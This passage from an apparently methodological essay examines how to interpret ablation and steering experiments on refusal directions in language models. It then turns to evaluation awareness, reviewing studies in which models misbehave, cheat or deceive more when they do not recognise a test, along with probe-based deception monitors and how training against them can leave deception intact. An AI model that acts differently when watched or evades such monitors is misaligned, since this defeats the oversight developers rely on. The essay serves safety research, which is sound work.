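Even if an effect is specific to the ablated direction, ablating that direction may have other effects. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction left most general benchmark scores nearly unchanged but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The direction may also help the model resist false claims, or it may have one broad function, such as caution about dubious content, that affects both refusal and truthfulness. A broad function is plausible because many TruthfulQA questions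 touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. One could test for it by checking whether the model loses points mainly on questions where it objected to the premise before ablation.

Nadaf's projection had a larger side effect. It kept the model from giving harmful answers on unrelated topics, but also from learning the bad advice in its training data. The model's score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to 0. That score comes from the same ratings as the main result, so anything that made all answers look better would lower it. Still, the result is not evidence that the subspace carries only the spread to new topics rather than bad advice in general.

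Side effects can also show that a direction's name is too narrow. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing Zhang and colleagues' text-image direction mainly affected spatial problems. In a 32-billion-parameter model, removing it also made the model worse at tracking which object had which visual property. Long non-spatial problems that required many updates also partly depended on the direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore avoid calling it a spatial direction.

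## Why surviving an ablation does not prove independence

Researchers also use ablations to argue that two behaviours have separate mechanisms. Suppose that ablating a refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, but the model still says "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Neither the surviving behaviour nor a right angle between the two behaviours' directions is enough to show that these ways of declining are independent.

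### Directions at right angles

If *r* and *v* are unit vectors at right angles, then *r*·*v* = 0, and projecting out *v* leaves the component along *r* unchanged:

*r*·(*x* − *v*(*v*·*x*)) = *r*·*x* − (*r*·*v*)(*v*·*x*) = *r*·*x*

Ablating *v* can change the component along *r* in later layers, even if the two directions are at right angles. Suppose an activation has components of 3 along *r* and 4 along *v*. Ablating *v* reduces the 4 to 0 and leaves the 3 unchanged at that layer. Suppose also that a unit in the next layer adds to the component along *r* the amount by which the component along *v* exceeds 1. In an ordinary run, the unit adds 3, so the component along *r* rises to 6. After the ablation, it adds nothing, and the component stays at 3.

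In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) compared two refusal directions. One was the usual difference in means, and they found the other by searching only among directions at right angles to the first. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and measured how closely the activation at the last token aligned with each direction. Ablating either direction reduced the activation's alignment with the other in later layers.

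A small cosine is also weak evidence of independence when activations vary in only a few dimensions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations in four chat models have about 8 to 15 effective dimensions just before the answer begins. In one, OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.10 with a direction for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation because 95% of chance comparisons fell below 0.41. But in 15 dimensions, nearly three in ten pairs of random directions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10, so a cosine this small could easily arise by chance.

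### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer in a chosen set,

cos(*x*, λ) = cos(*x* after ablating μ, λ)

cos(*x*, μ) = cos(*x* after ablating λ, μ)

The activations "after ablating" come from a run that ablates the direction at that layer and all earlier ones, so the criterion covers effects that build up through the network. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately meet the criterion when paired with the difference-in-means direction and with one another. Ablating any one of them reduced refusal more than ablating a random direction, although the effect got weaker with each new direction. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

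Two directions can meet the criterion for independence and still act through a shared mechanism later in the model. Suppose λ and μ each have a component of 3, neither affects the other, and the model refuses when the sum of the components exceeds 4. Ablating either direction lowers the sum to 3 and stops the refusal. If the threshold were 2, the model would still refuse after either ablation and would stop only if both directions were ablated.

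The cosine also depends on the activation's length. If an activation consists of a component of 3 along λ and a perpendicular component of 4 along μ, its cosine with λ is 3/5 = 0.6. Ablating μ raises this to 1, although the component along λ is still 3. The distortion is small when μ accounts for little of the activation, but comparing the components along λ would avoid it. Wollschläger and colleagues also measured and penalised changes only at the last token of harmful instructions, so the directions could still affect each other at other positions.

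### Ablating both directions

To find out whether two directions can stand in for each other, a researcher has to remove both. The full experiment has four conditions: no ablation, A removed, B removed, and both removed. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

Here are refusal rates for three imaginary models:

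| Removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| A | 92% | 66% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 76% | 12% |
| Both | 10% | 46% | 8% |
| Interaction | −76 points | 0 | +82 points |

In model 1, removing A lowers refusal by 4 points and removing B lowers it by 6, so each direction seems unimportant when ablated alone. Removing both lowers refusal by 86 points, which gives an interaction of −86 + 4 + 6 = −76. Either direction can sustain refusal without the other, as in an OR gate. In model 2, the effect of removing both directions equals the sum of their separate effects. In model 3, refusal requires both directions, so once one is removed, removing the other has little further effect.

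The interaction depends on what the researcher measures. In the example with components of 3 and a threshold of 2, the summed score is 6 in the ordinary run, 3 after either ablation and 0 after both, so the interaction in the score is −6 + 3 + 3 = 0. But the refusal rate falls from 100% to 0% only when both directions are removed, so its interaction is −100 points. A large interaction in the refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that one direction became active to compensate for the other. Measuring the model's preference for refusing as well as its refusal rate would help distinguish compensation from a threshold effect. Removing two directions also disturbs the activation more than removing one, so removing A plus a random direction would be a useful comparison for the joint ablation.

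Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The model answered more harmful requests with each further direction they ablated, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the new directions are not just copies of one another. Wollschläger and colleagues call the gains additive, but establishing that would require comparing each joint effect with the sum of the single effects. The gains also shrank after the fourth direction.

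Directions can also share a component even when ablating each one alone has little effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating any one of them reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on a common set of prompts, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%.

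Simple geometry could produce this pattern. Suppose each direction is an equal mix of a shared component and a component of its own, so that any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Projecting one direction out of an activation that lies along the shared component leaves half of that component. The average of all 11 directions points mostly along the shared component, so projecting out the average leaves only a twelfth. The size of the gap in the real models is less certain. In Qwen-7B, one of the single directions reversed 73.5% of refusals. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its small effect on the common set.

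### "Two Refusals or One?"

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) compares safety refusal with epistemic abstention, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't know enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference-in-means directions for the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.049 across layers and a maximum of 0.183. With the strongest safety ablation, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 0.98 to 0.16, while the abstention rate rose from 0.82 to 0.88.

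Aaliyan concludes that the same dominant direction does not mediate both refusal and abstention. The experiment supports this, because ablating the safety direction would have sharply reduced abstention if abstention depended on it as much as refusal does. But the behaviours may not be independent, because the safety direction could be one of several signals that support abstention, and the others could sustain it when that one is removed. Aaliyan had not found a direction that abstention depends on. Ablating the abstention direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe could read the relevant information from the activations with an accuracy of 1.00. Ablating both directions would test whether the safety direction can support abstention. If it can, abstention should fall by much more than the sum of the single effects.

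Later studies found closer links between the two behaviours:

| Study | Cosine between the directions | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | At most 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B | Ablating the safety direction doesn't reduce abstention |
| Son and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 at the most similar layer, in six models | Adding either direction generally increases refusal |
| Lim and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.68 in three models | Subtracting the abstention direction reduces safety refusal |

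The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference in cosines. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format, so that differences in subject matter would not make the directions differ. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase. The resulting directions had larger effects on Qwen3-4B than directions from unmatched datasets, and steering along the direction for one kind of abstention also changed the other kinds.

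Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, computed an abstention direction from harmless questions only, such as ones with missing information or a false premise. When they subtracted it, three models failed to refuse 72 to 100% of 100 harmful requests, compared with almost none before. They then removed the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with the refusal direction and subtracted only the rest. The effect was considerably weaker in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama still failed to refuse 87% of the requests, down from 88%. Abstention and refusal are therefore linked in Llama by more than the overlap between their directions.

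The finding doesn't contradict Aaliyan's, even though both studies used Llama 3.1 8B. Aaliyan removed the safety direction and measured abstention, while Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction and measured safety refusal. The abstention direction may affect safety refusal more than the safety direction affects abstention. The interventions also differ in strength. In Llama, Lim and colleagues subtracted a vector 65% as long as a typical activation, which may disrupt the model in ways that projecting out a direction would not. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left safety refusal near its original level, but they tried only one such vector per model.

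### What a double dissociation adds

A double dissociation here would require one ablation that stops safety refusal but not abstention, and another that does the reverse.

The second result rules out a simple explanation of the first. Suppose both behaviours depend on one signal, normally at 10, and that safety refusal needs it to be above 6 while abstention needs it to be above 2. An ablation that lowers the signal to 4 stops safety refusal but not abstention. No reduction in this signal could stop abstention but not safety refusal. So if another ablation does this, the two behaviours can't differ only in how much of the signal they need. Aaliyan's result is a single dissociation, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

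Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, came close to a double dissociation in Gemma 2 9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They used a sparse autoencoder to remove 250 features at layer 20 that were associated with one kind of prompt or the other.

| Features removed | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about itself |
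|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about itself | 95% | 35% |

Part of this pattern depends on how they counted refusals. Removing the features for questions about the model itself mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers, which revealed little more. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, evasions rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of answers were neither.

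Khindkar and Povarova point out that even a clean double dissociation at layer 20 would not show whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. They favour separate circuits because the effects of the two feature sets vary differently with depth. But at layer 31, removing the harmful-content features also made the model more willing to answer questions about itself. They attribute this to layer 31 producing the language of refusal, which would also be expected if the two detectors fed a shared final stage.

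*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removed weights instead of directions. Deleting at most about 0.001% of a model's weights greatly reduced the harmful content it produced, but the model could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. Disabling refusal instead left the model able to write harmful answers. Refusing and complying are opposites, so a single signal that pushes the model towards one or the other could produce both results. Disabling both is a good test of this explanation, and the model then often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a usable harmful answer. This is strong evidence that writing harmful answers requires something beyond the absence of refusal. The method also doesn't separate abilities automatically, since it could not separate factual knowledge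 from other abilities.

### When a null result is evidence of no effect

Both independence claims and double dissociations require evidence that an ablation left a behaviour unchanged. A non-significant change is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large effect. Aaliyan reports that the confidence interval for the change in abstention includes zero, so the data are compatible with no change, but also with every other value in the interval.

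Suppose the rates of 0.82 and 0.88 came from the same 100 questions, and that after the ablation the model abstains on 11 questions it had answered before and answers 5 it had abstained on. The abstention rate then rises by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to +14. This change is not statistically significant, but the result doesn't exclude a rise of 13 points.

An equivalence test assumes that a change is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first decides how large a change would matter, say 10 points in either direction. The test succeeds if the data rule out both a fall and a rise of at least that size. At the usual 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. For the 100 questions, the interval runs from about −0.5 to +12.5, so the test fails. With 400 questions and the same proportions, it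 runs from about +3 to +9, so the test succeeds. The change is then also significantly different from zero, which means the ablation does affect abstention, but by less than the researcher had decided would matter.

Khindkar and Povarova give intervals for how far each ablation changed the model's compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Features removed | Prompts | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
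| Harmful content | Harmful requests | +0.85 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Harmful content | Questions about itself | +0.05 | −0.25 to 0.35 |
| Questions about itself | Questions about itself | +0.20 | −0.15 to 0.55 |
| Questions about itself | Harmful requests | +0.05 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

If a change of 0.2 would matter, only the fourth row rules out a relevant effect. The second row has the same estimate, +0.05, but its interval is too wide. The third row shows the effect that the ablation was supposed to have, and it is also compatible with zero. A double dissociation requires that there be no relevant effect in either the second or the fourth row. With only 10 to 20 prompts per condition, the experiment establishes this only for the fourth.

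An ablation can also have a large effect without changing the overall abstention rate. If it makes a model abstain on 30 questions it used to answer and answer 30 it used to decline, the rate stays the same although 60 decisions have changed. Researchers should therefore report how many decisions changed each way and compare this with how many change under a random ablation.

### Harmfulness and refusal

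The best-known separation claim in this area is that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for harmless requests.

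Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told them to reply "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

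The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just another refusal direction, because a push towards refusing would favour "No". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. That direction promotes words of refusal such as "No", so it could keep the answer at "No" even if it also made the request seem more harmful. A question where "No" meant the request was harmful would separate these explanations.

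*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of 75 separately trained models, found that the token at the end of the instruction explained the readings along the harm direction in 71 of them, and therefore stopped using that direction for comparison. A direction from this position may also partly track how harmful and harmless prompts end, although that alone would not explain why steering changed the answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

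Separate representations can still be causally connected. If a model first judges a request to be harmful and then refuses because of that judgement, the judgement and the refusal can have directions at right angles and appear at different positions. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found such a pattern in a multilingual model, where the change that accompanied refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Ablating the refusal direction in such a model should leave the judgement intact because the judgement comes earlier, so its survival would not show whether refusal depends on it.

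Ablating each direction and measuring both outcomes could distinguish a chain from two independent mechanisms, provided that no backup takes over:

| | Harmfulness direction removed | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness causes refusal | Both the judgement and refusal fail | Only refusal fails |
| The two are independent | Only the judgement fails | Only refusal fails |

The existing evidence favours a chain from recognising harm to refusing. Zhao and colleagues produced refusals by steering along the harmfulness direction. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo-3's activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Copying along a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying along a wider set of moral directions, while the effect on moral judgement grew with the size of the set. This causal test covers only one model, and a related check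 suggested that refusal in Llama draws on broader moral content. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim a double dissociation between recognising harm and refusing, but when steering made two of their three models read ambiguous prompts as harmful, the models refused in over 93% of those cases.

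## Safety conclusions that rest on ablation results

Developers make similar inferences when they decide whether a model is safe to release. They give the model opportunities to misbehave and count how often it does. The count can be misleadingly low if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. One response is to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and repeat the evaluation. If the model still behaves well, developers may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its good behaviour does not depend on knowing about the test.

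A lot can depend on that conclusion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of how they did in the company's alignment assessment. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

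### The argument and its premises

The full argument has five premises:

1. The chosen direction represents the model's recognition that someone is testing it.
2. The intervention removes that recognition.
3. The intervention does not affect misbehaviour in any other way.
4. The tests would detect misbehaviour if the model were inclined to it.
5. Misbehaviour hardly changes.

The conclusion is that the model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising the test. The experiment measures only the fifth premise directly.

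The first premise can fail because "being in a test" may be the wrong variable. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change how often they made the right decision, but telling them what the evaluation was for did. Naming the correct objective had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. So an intervention could remove a model's belief that it is being tested but leave its belief that obeying the warning is what matters in the test, and the second belief may affect its behavior more.

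They also found that all six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Suppressing awareness might improve such models' behaviour, so a researcher who looks only for extra misbehaviour could miss that their behaviour depends on awareness.

The second premise can fail in the ways that earlier experiments on refusal and grammar showed: the model may have another copy of the information, or later layers may recover it. The type of intervention matters too. The evaluation-awareness experiments described here used steering or changed only the prompt, and none used projection. Suppose the component along the direction averages 6 in tests and 2 in ordinary use. Steering that subtracts 4 gives a test prompt an ordinary value, but subtracting only 1 leaves it at 5, still much closer to a test. Projection would set the component to 0 whatever the averages are, so it could make a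 prompt look more or less like a test. Steering at least moves the component in a known direction, but the researcher has to check that it moves far enough.

Researchers often check this by counting how often the model writes that it is in a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues compared a probe's score for each prompt with a judge's rating of whether the output showed awareness of a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six open models, and in four of them the probe did no better at its best layer than a random direction. The correlations were low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. In Olmo3-32B, only 6.1% of answers were rated above zero, so even a perfect probe could have reached a correlation of only about 0.41. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for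 Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks it among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

If the third premise fails, the result can be wrong in either direction. General damage can raise misbehaviour, because a model has to understand a request to notice that it is harmful. The developer would then believe that the model had behaved well only because it was being tested. Damage can also hide a real effect. Suppose losing awareness of the test makes a model attempt sabotage in 10% of runs instead of 2%, but the steering also makes it fail at four attempts in five. The rate of successful sabotage would again be 2%.

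The fourth premise is doubtful when a test uses an implausible scenario, or when the model would misbehave only if it were confident that it was in real use. Removing the model's belief that it is being tested does not necessarily give it that confidence. As with the AND gate, removing one signal is a different experiment from supplying another.

### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic describes such an experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report of test results published with the model. The researchers made four vectors by recording activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and one not, and taking the difference. Two vectors came from system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) that Hua and colleagues had written for an earlier study. The third, "Testing vs. Conversation", contrasted an AI in a simulated test conversation with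 an AI in a conversation. The fourth contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones.

They subtracted each vector at all layers with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. They chose this strength because it was about the highest that did not produce degenerate or otherwise unusual outputs. The limit is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the model treats a test as ordinary use.

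The control pairs had a similar structure but no connection to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Because the control vectors come from differences between real sentences, they are more demanding controls than random vectors. They are also easier to match for size than controls for projection, because the length of an added vector does not depend on the activation.

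Anthropic's automated audits test a model's behaviour across many simulated situations. In these audits, subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts, and smaller for power-seeking and unprompted deception. The other three vectors and the controls had substantially smaller effects.

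Steering made little difference in the other evaluations. Rates of research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, blackmail, cooperation with deceiving users and sycophancy all stayed near zero. Anthropic also tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on two sets of biology questions. Subtracting the awareness or refusal vectors did not significantly change the scores.

Some of these null results are less informative than others. The three weaker vectors also had much less effect on how often the model said it was in a test, so their small effects on behaviour may mean only that they failed to suppress awareness.

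In the blackmail test, Anthropic also looked for unstated awareness of being tested. It used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in plain language. Subtracting "Testing vs. Conversation" nearly eliminated written mentions of testing, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of the transcripts. So the absence of blackmail does not show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

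The oracle may have overstated the remaining awareness, though. It was run on 50 random tokens per transcript, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if even one description mentioned testing. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 2% of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness at all. Running it on ordinary conversations would provide a false-alarm rate for comparison.

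Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase in the audits. The model may help with misuse more often in real conversations than the unsteered tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and the steering removed a safeguard. One could distinguish these by giving the unsteered model realistic misuse requests that it does not take for tests. If the first interpretation is right, it should cooperate about as often as the steered model did in the audits. Under the second, it should still be suspicious of requests that seem like misuse and usually refuse them.

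### Later Claude models

The effect varies across models. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more than it had in other recent models. A developer therefore can't assume that a reassuring result from one model will hold for its successor.

According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model's internals show evaluation awareness, but gives little or no information about how that awareness changes its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

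This is a readout, not an intervention such as projection or steering, so random-vector controls do not apply to it. The definition requires the awareness to shape a choice, but a judge who sees the two together can't establish that one caused the other. The figures also don't measure whether the choices got better or worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on the automated audit. The 32% figure makes it important to know how much of that score depends on the model recognising the audit, and only an intervention could show this.

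The intervention can be a single sentence in the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

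This is good evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour on that task depends on what it believes about the test, although peralice calls the results very tentative. A sentence is also an ordinary input, so it avoids the problem of unnatural activations. But this sentence both announces a test and says that the test measures behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the second part could be what matters.

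### Test awareness and grading in open models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open 32-billion-parameter models. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differed in whether the websites and organisations seemed real or made up. A judge marked the passages in each model's reasoning that considered whether the request was a test. Probes distinguished these passages from ordinary reasoning with 93 to 95% accuracy.

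They steered by editing weights. In the feed-forward layers, they found the 800 rows of weights most similar to the probe direction, and added a multiple of the direction to each row to increase evaluation awareness or subtracted one to reduce it. In the model QwQ, 17.7% of outputs on the harmful requests showed evaluation awareness before the edit. Adding the direction raised this to 57.9%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.8%. The probe came from these requests, but the steering worked as well on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

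Compliance changed much less consistently. On the paired requests and HarmBench, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out the harmful task. On a third set, where the tasks required tools, increasing awareness made the models carry out more of the harmful tasks that looked hypothetical. For tasks that looked real, the effect differed between models, and in Qwen3 reducing awareness doubled the rate of compliance. Anyone who had run only the first two sets would have concluded that test awareness does not affect compliance.

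The direction may also capture more than awareness. Many of the marked passages combine suspicion of a test with a decision to refuse, as in "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests." QwQ carried out the task in 16.4% of cases with awareness and 38.8% of those without. A probe trained on this contrast could partly track refusal, so subtracting its direction might raise compliance even if awareness had no effect.

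A 2026 experiment on grading had a similar problem. Researchers used 270 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told Qwen3.6-27B that a script would check its answer and the other told it that a person would evaluate it. They added the difference in activations between the two at one layer. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill an employee in one fictional scenario and to leak secrets in another, but it also made the model deceive less in text adventure games.

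But the prompts differed in two ways, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged how good it was. Another researcher repeated the experiment with fewer prompts and separated the two. These are the rates at a strength of 0.3 in each direction:

| Vector | Killing, −0.3 | Killing, +0.3 | Leaking, −0.3 | Leaking, +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script rather than person | 14% | 84% | 34% | 92% |
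| Only who grades | 32% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Only what the grader rewards | 22% | 92% | 38% | 92% |
| Random | 54% | 36% | 94% | 48% |

Most of the effect on leaking seems to come from what the grader rewards rather than who the grader is. Reversing the sign of the random vector, which has no meaning, changed leaking by 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole change in leaking to the model's beliefs about grading. The effect on killing is more convincing, at 70 points against 18 for the random vector, although a single random vector doesn't show how much random vectors vary.

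### Testing the method on a planted habit

The best way to address these doubts is to try the method on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*. They continued training a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The documents also stated that a particular cue always means the model is in a test. They then trained the model on its own outputs to use type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use.

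The steering vector was made from the original model, before training added the habit, so it could not have been fitted to that habit. Adding the vector made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue for a test was present.

This answers the objection that steering could never reveal behaviour that depends on recognising a test. It also makes a null result more informative, because the method has found such a dependence where one existed. The planted habit may still differ from the behaviour that worries developers. The documents stated the rule in words, so the habit probably uses an explicit representation of being in an evaluation. A model that learned to behave well in tests through reinforcement learning might instead respond to superficial features of test environments, and this vector would not affect that response.

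Also, steering that works in one model may not work in another. Anthropic made two of its four vectors from Hua and colleagues' system prompts. In Opus 4.6, both had much weaker effects than "Testing vs. Conversation", including on how often the model mentioned tests. A developer should therefore plant a harmless habit in a copy of the model under assessment and check that steering removes it at the strength used in the safety tests. Planting several habits, some without a written description of the rule, would show which kinds of dependence the method misses.

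### Monitors built on probes

People also use ablation results to judge safety monitors that run a probe on a model's activations as it works and raise an alarm when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. If ablating the probe's direction does not change the model's behaviour, the monitor may seem to be measuring something irrelevant.

A direction can be useful for detecting deception even if ablating it has no effect on deception, because a signal can predict a behavior without causing it. Suppose a model sets the components along two directions, *r* and *s*, to 5 whenever it is about to deceive a user, and to 0 otherwise. Later layers use only *s* to produce the deceptive answer. Ablating *r* then has no effect on deception, but a monitor that raises an alarm when the component along *r* exceeds 2 is right every time.

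The null result does matter for how the monitor might fail. The monitor works only while *r* and *s* occur together, and they may not do so on unfamiliar prompts. Training could also separate them. If a developer penalises the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training can remove *r* and leave the deception unchanged. If later layers needed *r* to produce the deception, removing *r* would stop it unless the model learned another way to produce it. Evidence that the model uses the direction is therefore some reason to expect the monitor to keep working after such training. A null ablation removes that reason, but it doesn't lower the monitor's accuracy on prompts like those the developer has already tested.

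Conversely, a direction can influence behaviour without being a good basis for a monitor. Heidari and colleagues built their awareness direction from Hua and colleagues' pairs of prompts. When they added it to a model's activations, the model mentioned being in a test more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but the probe score along the same direction had hardly predicted which prompts would lead to such mentions. In the original Nemotron model, the direction's score at the last token distinguished test prompts from real conversations in the earliest layers but was around chance in later ones. In Hua and colleagues' version of the same model, a vector of this kind still changed the behaviour.

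Evidence that a monitor works has to come from testing its predictions at the point where it will run. In QwQ, Abdelnabi and Salem's probe was about 95% accurate when it read the passage where the model discussed being in a test, but only about 71% accurate at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor that has to warn before the model starts writing would have the lower accuracy.

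The monitor's usefulness also depends on its detection rate, its false alarm rate and how rare serious misbehaviour is, and ablation measures none of these. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of such cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million completions with 100 real cases, it would catch 95 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be right. It might still be useful for choosing which completions a slower check should examine.

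A developer who uses both a monitor and an ablation should use a different direction for each. If the model runs with *r* projected out, a monitor that reads *r* at the same point will get 0 for every input and never raise an alarm. Steering shifts every score at that point by the same amount, so the monitor would need a new threshold.

### What a developer could write

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Statements about interventions should be just as limited:

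| Result | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour does not change, and the model still shows signs of recognising the test | "This intervention did not increase misbehaviour on these tests. We do not know how the model would behave if it did not recognise them." |
| Misbehaviour does not change, several measures of awareness fall sharply, and the same steering removes a planted habit in a copy | "We found no sign that good behaviour on these tests depends on recognising them. We would probably have detected a dependence like the one we planted." |
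| Misbehaviour rises about as much with control vectors | "Many edits of this size disrupt the model's good behaviour. The result is not evidence about evaluation awareness." |
| Misbehaviour rises much more than with control vectors | "Our tests may underestimate misbehaviour in real use. The vector may also have weakened the model's ability to recognise misuse." |
| Ablating a monitor's direction does not change the behaviour | "The model can do without this direction on these prompts. We measured the monitor's accuracy separately, and we have not shown that it would survive training against it." |
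| Ablating a monitor's direction stops the behaviour | "The behaviour depends on something this ablation removes or disturbs. We measured the monitor's accuracy separately." |

For the first two rows, the developer also needs an equivalence test. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 audits fits the fourth row. Anthropic writes that the result suggests "to some extent" that the model may help with misuse more often in real use, and also gives the other explanation.

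None of these results would show that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Tests differ from real use in many ways besides whether the model believes it is being tested, including the length of the tasks and the people involved. Supporting that claim would require directly comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track this difference for its agents.
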